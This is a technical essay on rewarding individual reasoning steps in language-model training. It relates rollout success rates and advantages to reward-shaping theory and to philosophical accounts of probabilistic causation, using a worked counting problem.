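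$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\left[V^{\mu}(s_{h+1}) - V^{\mu}(s_h)\right] = R - V^{\mu}(s_1)$$

The starting success rate $V^{\mu}(s_1)$ depends on the problem and the completer, but not on the solution. If a developer adds the advantages to the outcome reward with weight $\alpha$, the total for a solution is

$$R + \alpha\left(R - V^{\mu}(s_1)\right) = (1+\alpha)R - \alpha V^{\mu}(s_1)$$

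Whichever policy earns the most outcome reward on average therefore also earns the most of this total, under any completer.

The counting problem shows what the sum leaves out. Here are two solutions, with invented success rates and a starting rate of 0.60.

| Solution | Step | Success rate after it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an error | There are 33 multiples of 3 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| | There are 20 multiples of 5 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
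| | 33 + 20 − 6 = 47 | 1 | +0.20 |
| With an error | There are 34 multiples of 3 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| | Correction: there are 33 | 0.70 | +0.50 |
| | There are 20 multiples of 5 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| | 33 + 20 − 6 = 47 | 1 | +0.20 |

Both columns of advantages add up to 0.40. The false claim lowers the total by 0.40, but the correction restores it. A solution that reached 47 through two uncorrected errors that cancelled out would also total 0.40. So at the optimum, this reward favors valid steps only to the extent that they affect the final answer, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on the written reasoning.

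This is a case of a general result about reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, considered bonuses of the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the state after the step, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and the *potential* $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. They proved that such bonuses leave the best policy unchanged, and that any other kind of bonus for moving between states can change it in some environments. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\Phi = V^{\mu}$, and with the potential set to zero for finished solutions, the outcome reward plus the bonus is exactly $A^{\mu}$.

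The potential does not have to be accurate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that the guarantee for tasks of finite length requires only that the potential be zero in every final state. Even a badly trained estimate of the success rate does not change which policy is best, provided that the rewards are differences between estimates and the final answer is actually checked. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that individual moves in a loop can still earn positive bonuses, but no policy can raise its total by looping. Similarly, a model cannot raise its total by making errors on purpose and collecting +0.50 for each correction.

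Some developers deliberately give up the guarantee. *SHAPE* (2026) discounts the potential after a long segment of reasoning, so the segment receives a smaller bonus unless it makes enough progress to justify its length. The standard bonus does not depend on a segment's length or on errors that are later corrected.

### Why success rates can mislead

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a corresponding theorem for advantages used as the only reward. A policy's expected total of $A^{\mu}$ equals its expected outcome reward minus the completer's. The completer's expected reward is fixed, so the same policy is best under the advantage reward and the outcome reward, whatever the completer. When a trained model predicts the advantages imperfectly, the possible loss grows with the model's error and the number of steps. It also depends on how well the training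 data covers the steps that other policies would take.

They show with a small counterexample that $Q$ has no such guarantee. A policy first goes left or right, then up or down. Their completer goes left first, then down, and it would go down whichever way the first move went. Left then down earns 0, and right then down earns 1/2, so $Q^{\mu}$ is 0 for left and 1/2 for right. At the second choice, $Q^{\mu}$ is the final reward.

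| Path | True reward | Sum of $Q^{\mu}$ | Sum of $A^{\mu}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, up | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Left, down | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Right, up | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Right, down | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A policy that maximizes the sum of $Q^{\mu}$ goes right and then up, and loses 1/3 of the available reward. The sum credits going right at the first step with the reward it leads to, then counts that reward again at the second step. The same flaw let the rephrasing model get credit for a success rate that its first line had not raised.

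The theorem concerns policies that maximize the *total* advantage, whereas the training rule of Setlur and colleagues credits each step with its own $A^{\mu}$ but not with the advantages of later steps. If the rule included those, the advantages from step $h$ onwards would add up to $R - V^{\mu}(s_h)$. Since $V^{\mu}(s_h)$ does not depend on which step the policy chooses at $s_h$, the average update would again be the outcome-only update, whatever the completer. The choice of completer can affect the average update only because the rule leaves out the later advantages.

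Leaving them out also removes the guarantee. Suppose a policy in the counterexample already takes the best path, and would go up if it were on the right. Its own success rates are then 1 for left and 2/3 for right. With the completer's advantages added, left scores $1 + 0$ and right scores $2/3 + \alpha/2$, so right scores higher whenever $\alpha$ is above 2/3. Setlur and colleagues used $\alpha = 5$ for the smaller model and 3 for the larger one. Accuracy still rose in their experiments, so the completer's guidance seems to have been worth the risk there, but the shaping theorem doesn't explain the gain.

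*TACO* (2026), which rewards a model for tool calls that improve its answer, applies the theorem more cautiously. It uses a difference of potentials, but the training algorithm rescales rewards within groups of solutions, and the potential only approximates the success rate. The paper therefore treats the theorem as an argument for the form of the reward and does not claim that the guarantee covers the whole training procedure.

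### Rollouts as value estimates

Rollouts can also guide training without any claim that they grade reasoning. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses them to improve PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO normally trains a second network to predict $V$, and uses those predictions to estimate advantages. VinePPO replaces the predictions with the average result of nine rollouts from the current policy at each step. These averages are supposed to change as the policy learns.

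Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the estimates by running 256 rollouts from each step and treating the resulting success rate as the true value. PPO's network came within 0.05 of that value for at most 65% of steps, while estimates from nine rollouts came that close for 70 to 90%. The network's accuracy at picking the best of five possible next steps stayed near chance for most of training. The rollouts also showed that most steps barely changed the chance of success. In one solution, a single step raised it so much that the model always finished correctly afterward. A label that measures usefulness will therefore be close to zero for most steps, including most valid ones.

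VinePPO was more accurate than PPO on both MATH and GSM8K, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. It also did better than GRPO and RLOO, two algorithms that give every step in a solution the same credit. Each iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger one. Even so, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time for the smaller model and two thirds for the larger.

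VinePPO's gains are consistent with the argument that a policy's own advantages add nothing, because that argument concerns the average update when the estimates are exact, and VinePPO gains by estimating the advantages better. Setlur and colleagues describe VinePPO as the special case in which the completer and the policy are the same, and they expect smaller gains from it than from a well-chosen completer. They base this expectation on their theorem and the toy experiment, not on a direct comparison in training on mathematical problems. Their outcome-only training also relied on a learned value network. If that network estimated values as poorly as PPO's, some of the improvement they credit to a separate completer might have come from better estimates alone.

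### Usefulness without rollouts

A cheaper measure of progress asks how likely the model finds the right answer after each step. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, call this *step efficacy*. They append the known answer to the partial solution and compute the average log-probability, $L_i$, that the model gives to the answer's tokens, the small units of text it writes. The efficacy of step $i$ is the change:

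$$\Delta_i = L_i - L_{i-1}$$

Like advantages, these differences add up to the final value minus the starting value. But they measure usefulness for answering immediately, whereas a rollout lets the model keep reasoning. For example, deciding to count the integers divisible by neither 3 nor 5 might greatly help a model that can carry out the count, but barely raise the probability that it writes "47" next.

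Zhou and colleagues combine efficacy with a measure of how much later reasoning depends on a step. A language model marks which steps support which others, and a program passes credit back from the final answer along those links. They need both measures because an incorrect step can support everything that follows it. For a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, the combination gave 81.90% accuracy with an average of 352 tokens per solution. Removing efficacy changed these figures to 81.32% and 370 tokens, while removing the dependency measure changed them to 78.30% and 459 tokens.

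Efficacy added 0.58 points, which is within the variation between repeated samples on the individual benchmarks, so the gain is weak evidence that efficacy improves accuracy. The dependency measure added more, although it ignores whether the final answer is right. A policy can apparently learn a good deal from knowing which steps the rest of a solution used, and this is a different kind of usefulness from raising the chance of success.

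## The view that a step label measures causal contribution

Some philosophical theories define a cause as an event that makes its effect more probable. If they are right, a step that raises the chance of a correct answer is a cause of that answer, and rollouts might measure how much the step contributes. This contribution would be a fact about how the completer produces answers, and would not depend on whether the step is valid or what a developer wants the label for.

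### Causes that raise the probability of their effects

In its simplest form, the *probability-raising account* holds that an event $C$ causes an event $E$ if $E$ is more probable when $C$ occurs than when it doesn't:

$$P(E \mid C) > P(E \mid \neg C)$$

This allows for causes that sometimes fail. Smoking causes lung cancer even though many smokers never get it. The inequality also excludes events that make no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives the example of salt that a sorcerer has hexed. The salt dissolves whenever someone puts it in water, but so does ordinary salt, so the hex does not cause it to dissolve.

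The inequality can't be the whole definition, because it is symmetric. If $C$ makes $E$ more probable, then $E$ also makes $C$ more probable. The inequality also holds between events that merely share a cause. When the air pressure drops, the mercury in a barometer falls and a storm often follows, so a falling barometer makes a storm more probable without causing it.

Hans Reichenbach, in a book that appeared in 1956 after his death, and Patrick Suppes, in 1970, independently proposed equivalent solutions. They required a cause to come before its effect, and they required that no other event, earlier than the cause or simultaneous with it, *screens off* the effect from it. An event $B$ screens off $E$ from $C$ if $C$ makes no further difference to the probability of $E$ once $B$ has occurred:

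$$P(E \mid C \,\&\, B) = P(E \mid B)$$

The drop in air pressure screens off the storm from the barometer. Given that the pressure has dropped, a storm is equally likely whatever the barometer shows.

Other causes can also hide or even reverse a real effect in the overall figures, a problem known as Simpson's paradox. In 1979, Nancy Cartwright therefore proposed comparing only cases that agree on the other causes of $E$, except those that $C$ itself brings about. For example, to find out whether smoking causes cancer, we should not hold fixed the amount of tar in the lungs, since smoking does its damage through the tar. Applying the rule requires some prior causal knowledge, so it cannot define causation in purely probabilistic terms. Weinberger writes in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising* that almost all proponents of probabilistic accounts since Cartwright have accepted this limit.

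These theories mostly concern *tendencies*. "Smoking causes lung cancer" describes a tendency, and it is true even though some smokers stay healthy. "Jill's smoking caused her lung cancer" describes an *actual cause*, and it can be true only if Jill smoked and got lung cancer. Hitchcock, in *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?*, argues that the most troubling counterexamples, such as one in which two gunmen fire at a vase and only one hits it, threaten only theories of actual causes. Probabilistic theories of tendencies would remain attractive even if nobody could answer these counterexamples.

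### From the soft label to the advantage

Philosophers developed these theories for cases like smoking and storms, so applying them to step labels needs a separate argument. Let $C$ be the event that the policy writes a given step, let $E$ be the event that the final answer is right, and let the problem and the earlier steps be the background. The soft label then estimates $P(E \mid C)$ in that background, which is the success rate $Q$ and only the left side of the inequality. A soft label of 1 might belong to a step that raised the chance of success from 0.2 to 1, or to one that made no difference, like the sorcerer's hex or the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" in Setlur and colleagues' experiment.

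Sprenger (2017), in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, discusses an assassin who poisons a king's wine while a reliable second assassin waits to shoot the king if he doesn't drink it. The king drinks and dies. His probability of dying was close to 1 given the poison, but it would also have been close to 1 without it. Sprenger concludes that $P(E \mid C)$, the probability of the effect given the cause, measures whether the cause is sufficient for the effect, not how much difference it makes. A strong completer is like the second assassin, since it can reach a right answer from almost any step.

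The advantage, $A = Q - V$, does make a comparison. In *Direct Advantage Estimation*, Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021) argue that it is the causal effect of an action. They start from a standard definition in statistics, where the effect of a treatment is the difference between its outcome and that of another treatment. Reinforcement learning usually involves more than two possible actions, so this definition requires a choice of which to compare. Pan and colleagues compare each action with what would normally have happened, meaning the average over everything the policy might have done. The effect of an action on the expected reward then equals its advantage.

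They illustrate this with a simple game. On each turn the player earns 1 for going up or 0 for going down, and both moves lead to the same next turn. The $Q$ of going up includes all the rewards the player will collect later, although the move has no influence on them. Those later rewards cancel out in the advantage.

The probability-raising inequality compares a step with its absence, whereas the advantage compares it with an average that includes the step itself. To relate the two, let $p$ be the probability that the completer takes the step, and let $Q'$ be the success rate when it takes some other step. The success rate beforehand is a mixture of the two cases:

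$$V = pQ + (1-p)Q'$$

Subtracting this from $Q$ gives

$$A = Q - pQ - (1-p)Q' = (1-p)(Q - Q')$$

In the counting problem, the completer starts with the multiples of 3 two times in three, so the advantage of this opening is $\tfrac{1}{3}(0.70 - 0.40) = 0.10$. The advantage of the other opening is $\tfrac{2}{3}(0.40 - 0.70) = -0.20$, and both values match the earlier calculation. Unless the completer is certain to take a step, the step's advantage is positive exactly when $Q$ is greater than $Q'$, which is when the step raises the probability of success.

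Sprenger lists all three quantities among the measures of causal strength that others have proposed:

| Quantity | Name in Sprenger's list | Count the multiples of 3 | Count the integers divisible by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Q$ | Pearl | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| $Q - V = A$ | Suppes | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| $Q - Q'$ | Eells | +0.30 | −0.30 |

Sprenger prefers $Q - Q'$ and objects to the factor $1-p$. If a drug trial has 100 treated patients and 50 controls, Suppes's measure cannot exceed 1/3. With 50 treated patients and 100 controls, the limit is 2/3, although the drug is the same. A step's advantage has the same problem. Suppose a completer writes a step 99 times in 100, succeeds 70% of the time when it does, and always fails when it doesn't. The step is indispensable, yet its advantage is $0.01 \times 0.70 = 0.007$. In the game, going up always earns 1 more than going down, but the advantage of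 going up is only 0.1 for a policy that goes up nine times in ten.

The factor makes sense for training because a policy can't gain much by taking a step more often if it nearly always takes it already. It also keeps the advantage of a step written in ordinary language from depending on how many equally successful ways there are to word it. Suppose the completer has ten equally likely ways to word the first opening, all with a success rate of 0.70. The alternatives to any one wording now include the other nine, so $Q'$ rises from 0.40 to 0.59 and $Q - Q'$ falls from 0.30 to 0.11, but the advantage remains 0.10. Anyone using Sprenger's preferred measure must therefore first decide which wordings count as the same step.

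In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) compare ten measures of an action's influence and mark the advantage as lacking causality, meaning that it doesn't separate the action's effects from spurious correlations. They see elements of causality in the *distributional advantage*, which measures how much an action changes the whole distribution of possible rewards. But when the only outcomes are a right and a wrong answer, the success rate determines that whole distribution. The distributional advantage then depends on $Q$ and $V$ alone, so for step labels it has no better claim to be causal than the ordinary advantage. It is also never negative, so it can't distinguish a helpful step from a harmful one. Whether the ordinary advantage reflects a spurious correlation depends on how the labeller obtains $Q$ and $V$.

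### Why rollouts restart from a fixed prefix

Suppose that a developer has a collection of finished solutions and wants to know whether the line "this is easy to check" helps. Half of the solutions begin correctly, and 80% of those reach the right answer. The other half begin with an error, and only 20% of those do. The line itself has no effect, but it appears in 80% of the solutions that begin correctly and 20% of those that begin with an error. The success rates, again with invented numbers, are

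$$\text{with the line: } 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

$$\text{without it: } 0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$$

The line seems to more than double the chance of success, but it only reflects the quality of the opening, as a barometer reflects air pressure without causing the weather.

Rollouts avoid this mistake because they all continue from the same prefix. A language model picks its next step using that prefix and random numbers from the sampling program. The random numbers are unrelated to the earlier steps, so with the prefix fixed, no earlier step can make both this step and a right answer more likely. Medical researchers avoid the same mistake by choosing at random which patients receive a drug. For the same reason, Pan and colleagues can define causal effects without special methods, as long as the agent observes the full state of its environment.

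A labeller can also insert a step that the completer would hardly ever write. With the prefix held fixed, the inserted step has the same success rate as it would if the completer had sampled it, because the completer receives only the text and continues from it in the same way. In general, intervening differs from observing. For example, pushing a barometer's mercury down by hand does not bring the storm that a natural fall would predict.

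Comparing soft labels from different solutions loses this protection. The useless line would get a soft label of about 0.8 after a correct opening and about 0.2 after an error. Its advantage would be zero both times, because the success rate was already 0.8 or 0.2 before the line. A causal reading therefore has to start from the advantage or another comparison within one prefix.

### What the causal reading leaves open

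A step's effect depends on what would have replaced it. Hitchcock argues that causal claims are always relative to an alternative. If Susan stole a bicycle and the police arrested her, stealing it caused her arrest compared with buying it, but not compared with stealing something else. Similarly, writing "there are 33 multiples of 3" might help a great deal compared with writing "there are 34", but hardly at all compared with starting on the multiples of 5.

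The advantage averages these comparisons, weighting each alternative by how often the completer would have taken it. It can therefore change even when the step stays the same. If the completer's success rate after counting the integers divisible by neither rose from 0.40 to 0.95, the advantage of counting the multiples of 3 would fall from +0.10 to −0.08, even though counting the multiples of 3 still led to the right answer 70% of the time. Pan and colleagues expected advantages to be more stable than $Q$ while a policy learns, and found this in a version of the video game Breakout. But they warn that advantages are also unstable in "tree-like" environments, where different actions lead to entirely different branches. Written solutions are tree-like because two solutions that differ at one step never return to the same text.

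The advantage also measures a step's average effect across rollouts, which can differ from its effect in a particular solution. A solution might start with a plan to count the multiples of 3, switch to the other method after two lines, and reach 47 that way. Stating the plan raised the chance of success by 0.10, but may have had nothing to do with how this solution reached its answer.

Finally, logical support is different from causation. The number 47 follows from the counts 33, 20 and 6 whether or not anyone writes them down. Writing them down can be a cause, because it makes the completer more likely to write "47". A false line can have such effects too, so the advantage does not measure validity even when it is read causally.

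Theories of causation normally require a cause and its effect to be distinct, so neither can logically imply the other or be part of it. The last step of a solution often doesn't meet this requirement. In the counting problem, the line $33 + 20 - 6 = 47$ had an advantage of +0.20, which measures the remaining chance that the completer would have gone wrong. But the line already states the final answer, so there is no later, separate event for it to cause. The advantages of a solution add up to its outcome minus the starting success rate only if the last step's advantage is included, so the sum is not purely a sum of causal effects.

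### The case for an objective effect

A causal effect can depend on a comparison and still be objective. A drug may work much better than a placebo and slightly worse than an older drug, and both are facts about the drug. A step's effect is also objective once we have named the completer, the prefix and the alternatives, because the completer's weights and sampling settings then determine $Q$ and $Q'$, regardless of anyone's opinion of the step.

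Rollouts also provide unusually good evidence about these quantities. A labeller can restart a completer from the same prefix a thousand times, whereas a doctor can't give a patient a drug, return the patient to exactly the same condition and then withhold it. Most causal claims in medicine and economics rest on comparisons between different people or countries. For a step, the main remaining source of error is the limited number of rollouts, and running more of them reduces it.

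A labeller who dislikes the completer's mixture of alternatives can choose a different comparison. For example, comparing rollouts after "there are 33 multiples of 3" with rollouts after "there are 34" would measure what the correct number contributes relative to that mistake. The result wouldn't depend on how often the completer makes the mistake.

In *Of Humean Bondage* (2003), Hitchcock questions whether every concrete situation contains one objective fact about whether two events stand in the causal relation. The causal reading of step labels doesn't require such a fact, because it needs only a set of effects, each relative to a stated comparison. The phrase "the causal contribution of this step" is therefore incomplete unless the comparison is specified.

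An advantage averages a step's effect over the different ways the completer might continue. The philosopher Ellery Eells called the average effect "a sorry excuse for a causal concept" because it can hide large differences between cases. Weinberger defends averages with an example about exercise. Suppose exercise lowers the risk of heart disease by 0.2 for the quarter of a population with a family history of the disease and by 0.1 for everyone else. The average reduction is then $0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.125$, and a study can estimate it correctly without recording anyone's family history. An advantage likewise correctly describes the whole set of continuations, even if the step helps in some and does harm in others.

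### Papineau's criticism

David Papineau once defended the view that causation is nothing more than a pattern of correlations. In *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (2025), he now rejects that view and concludes that "probabilistic theories of causation are no good".

Some of his counterexamples are correlations without a causal link. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen since 1800, so they are correlated. Other correlations appear when researchers select cases by a shared effect. Anxiety and weight both raise blood pressure, so among people with the same blood pressure, the more anxious tend to weigh less, even if neither affects the other.

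Developers could make both mistakes with ordinary training data. A phrase might become more common during training while accuracy also rises, and a study that included only solutions with right answers would be selecting them by an outcome that their steps affect. Rollouts avoid both if they all come from one fixed completer and the labeller counts the failures too.

Papineau gives more weight to causes that leave no correlation. In an example from 1976, birth control pills can cause thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause it too. If the two effects cancel exactly, women who take the pill get thrombosis no more often than women who don't. This would be a remarkable coincidence, but a theory of what causation is has to allow for it. Similarly, a step might make the arithmetic easier but add a subtraction that the completer tends to forget, leaving an advantage of zero.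 Weinberger's treatment of such cases suggests that zero is the correct net effect. An advantage of zero therefore doesn't show that a step had no influence.

Papineau's simpler example, taken from Judea Pearl, is harder to dismiss. A bell rings if two fair coins land on the same side. Each toss helps determine whether the bell rings, but neither result alone changes the probability that it rings from one half. The counting problem can work the same way. A solver can start by counting the integers divisible by 3 or 5, or by counting those divisible by neither. It can then report the count or subtract it from 100. The answer is right only if the second choice fits the first.

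Suppose a completer counts perfectly but then forgets what it was counting, and half the time decides to subtract. Both openings have a success rate of 0.50 and an advantage of zero. The decision to report or subtract then has an advantage of +0.50 or −0.50, so it gets all the credit or blame for a result that depends equally on both choices. The advantage of the opening alone cannot show this dependence, but rollouts from all four combinations of opening and decision would, because two would always succeed and two would always fail.

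Papineau also points out that knowing what a factor tends to cause isn't enough to identify the cause in a particular case. Jane Doe smokes and gets lung cancer, but asbestos exposure may have caused it. A defender of this view can accept the point and claim only that rollouts measure tendencies.

The objections are about what causation is, while reading step labels causally requires only a way to measure it. Papineau's theory also seems to fit language models well. He holds that causation consists in laws by which earlier quantities and independent random influences together determine later quantities. A language model produces each piece of text from the text before it and a fresh random number, so a step can count as a cause of the final answer on his theory.

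Papineau also explains why average effects are worth knowing. If an action is independent of the other causes of a result and never prevents it, then $P(E \mid C) - P(E \mid \neg C)$ is the probability that the action is *decisive*, meaning that the result occurs with the action and would not have occurred without it. Restarting from a fixed prefix ensures independence, but the second condition can fail because a step can prevent success. With some random numbers, the completer might succeed after counting the integers divisible by neither and fail after counting the multiples of 3.

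The difference of 0.30 between the two openings is therefore the chance that counting the multiples of 3 is decisive for success, minus the chance that it is decisive for failure. If success after one opening is independent of success after the other, these chances are $0.70 \times 0.60 = 0.42$ and $0.30 \times 0.40 = 0.12$. They could also be 0.30 and zero with the same success rates. A completer choosing between the two openings needs only the difference. Papineau makes the same point about smoking, arguing that Jane Doe has a reason not to smoke even if she can't know whether it would make the difference in her case.

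## When valid steps score low

Critics of the probability-raising account have collected examples of causes that make their effects less likely, or barely more likely. Written solutions contain similar cases, where a valid step can get a low label. Applying the critics' examples to reasoning steps extends the philosophers' arguments, and the success rates in the resulting examples are invented. The success rate $Q$, the advantage $A$ and the hard label fail on different steps.

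### A sliced shot that goes in

The best-known case is Deborah Rosen's golf example, which Suppes presented in 1970 and Hitchcock retells. A golfer slices her drive, sending the ball well to the right of the hole. It hits a tree trunk, bounces back and drops into the cup. The slice caused the hole-in-one even though it had made one less likely.

In the counting problem, the opening that counts the integers divisible by neither 3 nor 5 lowers the completer's chance of success from 0.60 to 0.40. In the rollouts that succeed, the completer may well use this opening to reach the answer, by finding 53 such integers and writing $100 - 53 = 47$. This case resembles the golfer's only in its probabilities, because the golfer needed a lucky bounce, while this opening leads to 47 for anyone who counts correctly.

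The opening step is valid but has an advantage of −0.20, so treating a negative advantage as a sign of error would misclassify it. Its soft label of about 0.40 doesn't show that it is valid either. Of the three measures, only the hard label from eight rollouts is usually right in this case, labeling the step "correct" 98% of the time.

Hitchcock responds to the golfer case by arguing that a cause can be absent in many ways. The golfer could have hit the ball squarely, missed it, or not swung. The slice made the hole-in-one less likely than a square hit would have, and we say that the ball went in despite the slice. But the slice also made the hole-in-one more likely than if the golfer hadn't swung, and in that sense we say that the slice caused it. Hitchcock holds that neither alternative is objectively the right one, so both statements can be true.

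The same treatment gives the opening several effects:

| Alternative to the opening | Success rate of the alternative | Effect of the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Stop without answering | 0 | +0.40 |
| Claim that there are 34 multiples of 3 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| Let the completer choose as usual | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Count the multiples of 3 | 0.70 | −0.30 |

Two of these comparisons already serve as labels. Comparing a step with stopping gives $Q$, and with unlimited rollouts the hard label is "correct" whenever $Q$ is above zero. Comparing the step with the completer's usual choice gives the advantage, $A$. The same step can therefore have a "correct" hard label and a negative advantage, just as both statements about the golfer can be true.

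A theory of causation doesn't have to specify the alternative, but a developer who trains a grader on one number per step has to pick one. For a policy choosing what to write next, its own usual choice is a sensible standard, and the label of −0.20 then correctly shows that this completer would do better with the other opening. But no choice of alternative makes the label a measure of validity. Each one sets a cut-off that $Q$ has to exceed (0, 0.20, 0.60 or 0.70 in the table), and the opening is valid whichever cut-off is used.

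Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, wanted a "correct" label to mean that a step was both right and helpful. They divided the success rate after each step by the rate before it and labelled the step correct if the ratio reached a threshold. They tried several thresholds, training a seven-billion-parameter grader on the resulting labels. A threshold of 1, which rejects any step that lowers the success rate, gave an average F1 of 72.3 on ProcessBench. A threshold of 0.8 gave 75.2, and the ordinary hard label gave 73.2. Our opening has a ratio of $0.40/0.60 = 0.67$, so it would fail both thresholds.

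Sampling noise probably causes part of the strict rule's harm. Zhao and colleagues ran 64 rollouts per step on problems of middling difficulty. If the true success rate stays at 0.60, the second estimate will still fall below the first about 46% of the time, but below 0.8 times the first only about 6% of the time. The strict rule also doesn't always do worse than the hard label. When the grader voted over eight separate readings of each solution, the strict rule scored 79.0 and the hard label 78.5, while the 0.8 threshold still led with 80.5.

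### A shortcut that invites a slip

In Hesslow's 1976 example, birth control pills promote thrombosis directly but also prevent it by preventing pregnancy. Hitchcock considers women who are likely to become pregnant but are otherwise at low risk because they are under 35 and don't smoke. For them, the pills lower the overall chance of thrombosis. He compares the two routes to the component forces on an object. Each route has a *component effect*, and together they produce a *net effect*. Whether the pills cause thrombosis depends on which effect we mean.

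A valid step can also both help and hurt the completer. Suppose the completer has decided to count the integers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by neither 3 nor 5, and next notes that every 15 consecutive integers contain 8 of them. This replaces a long list with a short multiplication. But 100 is not a multiple of 15, and the completer often forgets to count the leftover integers from 91 to 100.

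| Next step | Counts without a mistake | Remembers 91 to 100 | Remembers to subtract from 100 | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the integers one by one | 0.55 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Use blocks of 15 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.36 |

The shortcut makes the count easier, which raises the chance of success from 0.44 to $0.90 \times 0.80 = 0.72$. The forgotten block then halves this to 0.36, for a net drop of 0.08. If the completer uses each method half the time, the shortcut's advantage is −0.04.

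Hitchcock uses two examples to show when net and component effects matter. Carla could easily become pregnant but refuses the pill because it causes thrombosis. Her reasoning is faulty because her risk of thrombosis is greater without the pill, and only the net effect matters for her decision. A drug company asked to make a safer pill can't refuse because its pill already prevents thrombosis. The company needs to know about the harmful component because it may be able to remove it and keep the contraceptive effect. Hitchcock adds that manufacturers have largely done so.

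A completer that must finish the problem with its current skills is in Carla's position, and $Q$ and $A$ are correctly higher for listing the integers. A developer is more like the drug company. If training could fix the forgotten block, the shortcut would succeed 72% of the time and listing only 44%, so penalizing the shortcut would discourage the better method for a fault elsewhere. The developer would therefore be wrong to treat $A$, or a comparison of the two $Q$ values, as a judgment of the method. The hard label is "correct" 97% of the time for the shortcut and 99% for listing, which is right about validity but gives almost no other information about either method.

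Rollouts can measure the components if the labeller intervenes again later in the solution. After the shortcut, the labeller could insert a reminder that the integers from 91 to 100 need a separate count, then run new rollouts from there. If the reminder changed nothing else, the success rate would be 0.72. Ordinary advantages also give a partial clue. Once the completer has correctly counted 48 integers up to 90, its chance of success is 0.40, and counting the other five raises this to 0.80. That later step gets an advantage of +0.40 for avoiding a slip whose risk had already lowered the shortcut's label.

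### Necessary steps that almost always appear

A necessary step has an advantage close to zero when the completer is almost certain to take it anyway, because the advantage includes the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the completer's chance of taking the step. Suppose another completer has counted 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. In 98% of its rollouts it then notes that 6 numbers are multiples of both, and from there it succeeds 70% of the time. In the other 2% it omits this step and wrongly answers 53. The success rate before the step is $0.98 \times 0.70 = 0.686$, so the step's advantage is only $0.70 - 0.686 = 0.014$.

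This step raises the probability of success from 0 to 0.70, so the basic inequality classifies it correctly, but the size of the advantage is misleading.

This step scores well on both $Q$ and the hard label, because the soft label is around 0.70 and eight rollouts almost never all fail. $A$ is misleading if a developer takes it to measure how much the solution needs the step. It is also very hard to estimate. To get the estimate's standard deviation down to half the true advantage, a labeller would need roughly 8,700 rollouts from the point before the step and as many from the point after it. Sampling next steps until the completer omits this one, and then comparing eight rollouts from each version, takes far less compute. The completer omits the step in one sample in 50 on average, and sampling one step takes much less compute than a rollout.

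Leaving the step out has an advantage of −0.686, which shows that the completer depends on it, but only one solution in 50 omits it. A grader trained on solutions sampled from this completer will therefore get many labels near zero for the necessary step and very few for its omission.

Human labels can separate a necessary step from one that is correct but makes no progress. Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark the second kind neutral, and solutions in the first phase of their project often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps. Noting the 6 shared multiples would be labelled positive and restating the problem neutral, yet both have an advantage close to zero. So does a useful step that the completer would have written a little later anyway.

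### A helpful move that looks harmful

Simpson's paradox can make a cause appear to prevent its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a hypothetical example in which people in the country smoke much more than people in cities, and city pollution causes even more lung cancer than smoking does. Smokers may then get lung cancer less often than non-smokers overall, even though smoking raises the risk in both places.

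Suppose a valid move, such as checking small cases first, improves the chance of success on every problem, but a policy uses it mainly on hard problems. Say 80% of the solutions that use the move are to hard problems, and 80% of the solutions that don't are to easy ones.

| | With the move | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Hard problems | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| All problems | 0.42 | 0.72 |

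The bottom row comes from

$$0.2 \times 0.90 + 0.8 \times 0.30 = 0.42 \qquad 0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.72$$

The move passes Cartwright's test because it raises the chance of success in every background context. Brian Skyrms's weaker test requires a cause to raise the probability in at least one context and lower it in none. John Dupré later objected that we would still say smoking causes cancer even if a rare gene made smoking protective for a few people. He proposed taking a weighted average over contexts. If half of all problems are hard, the average chance of success is 0.60 with the move and 0.525 without it. A randomized trial would find the same difference of 0.075.

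The paradox doesn't affect a label for a single prefix, because the prefix includes the problem, so the rollouts in one comparison are all for an easy problem or all for a hard one. If the collection has as many solutions with the move as without it, the policy uses the move on 20% of its attempts at easy problems and 80% of its attempts at hard ones. The move's advantage is then $0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.04$ on easy problems and $0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.02$ on hard ones, which are both positive.

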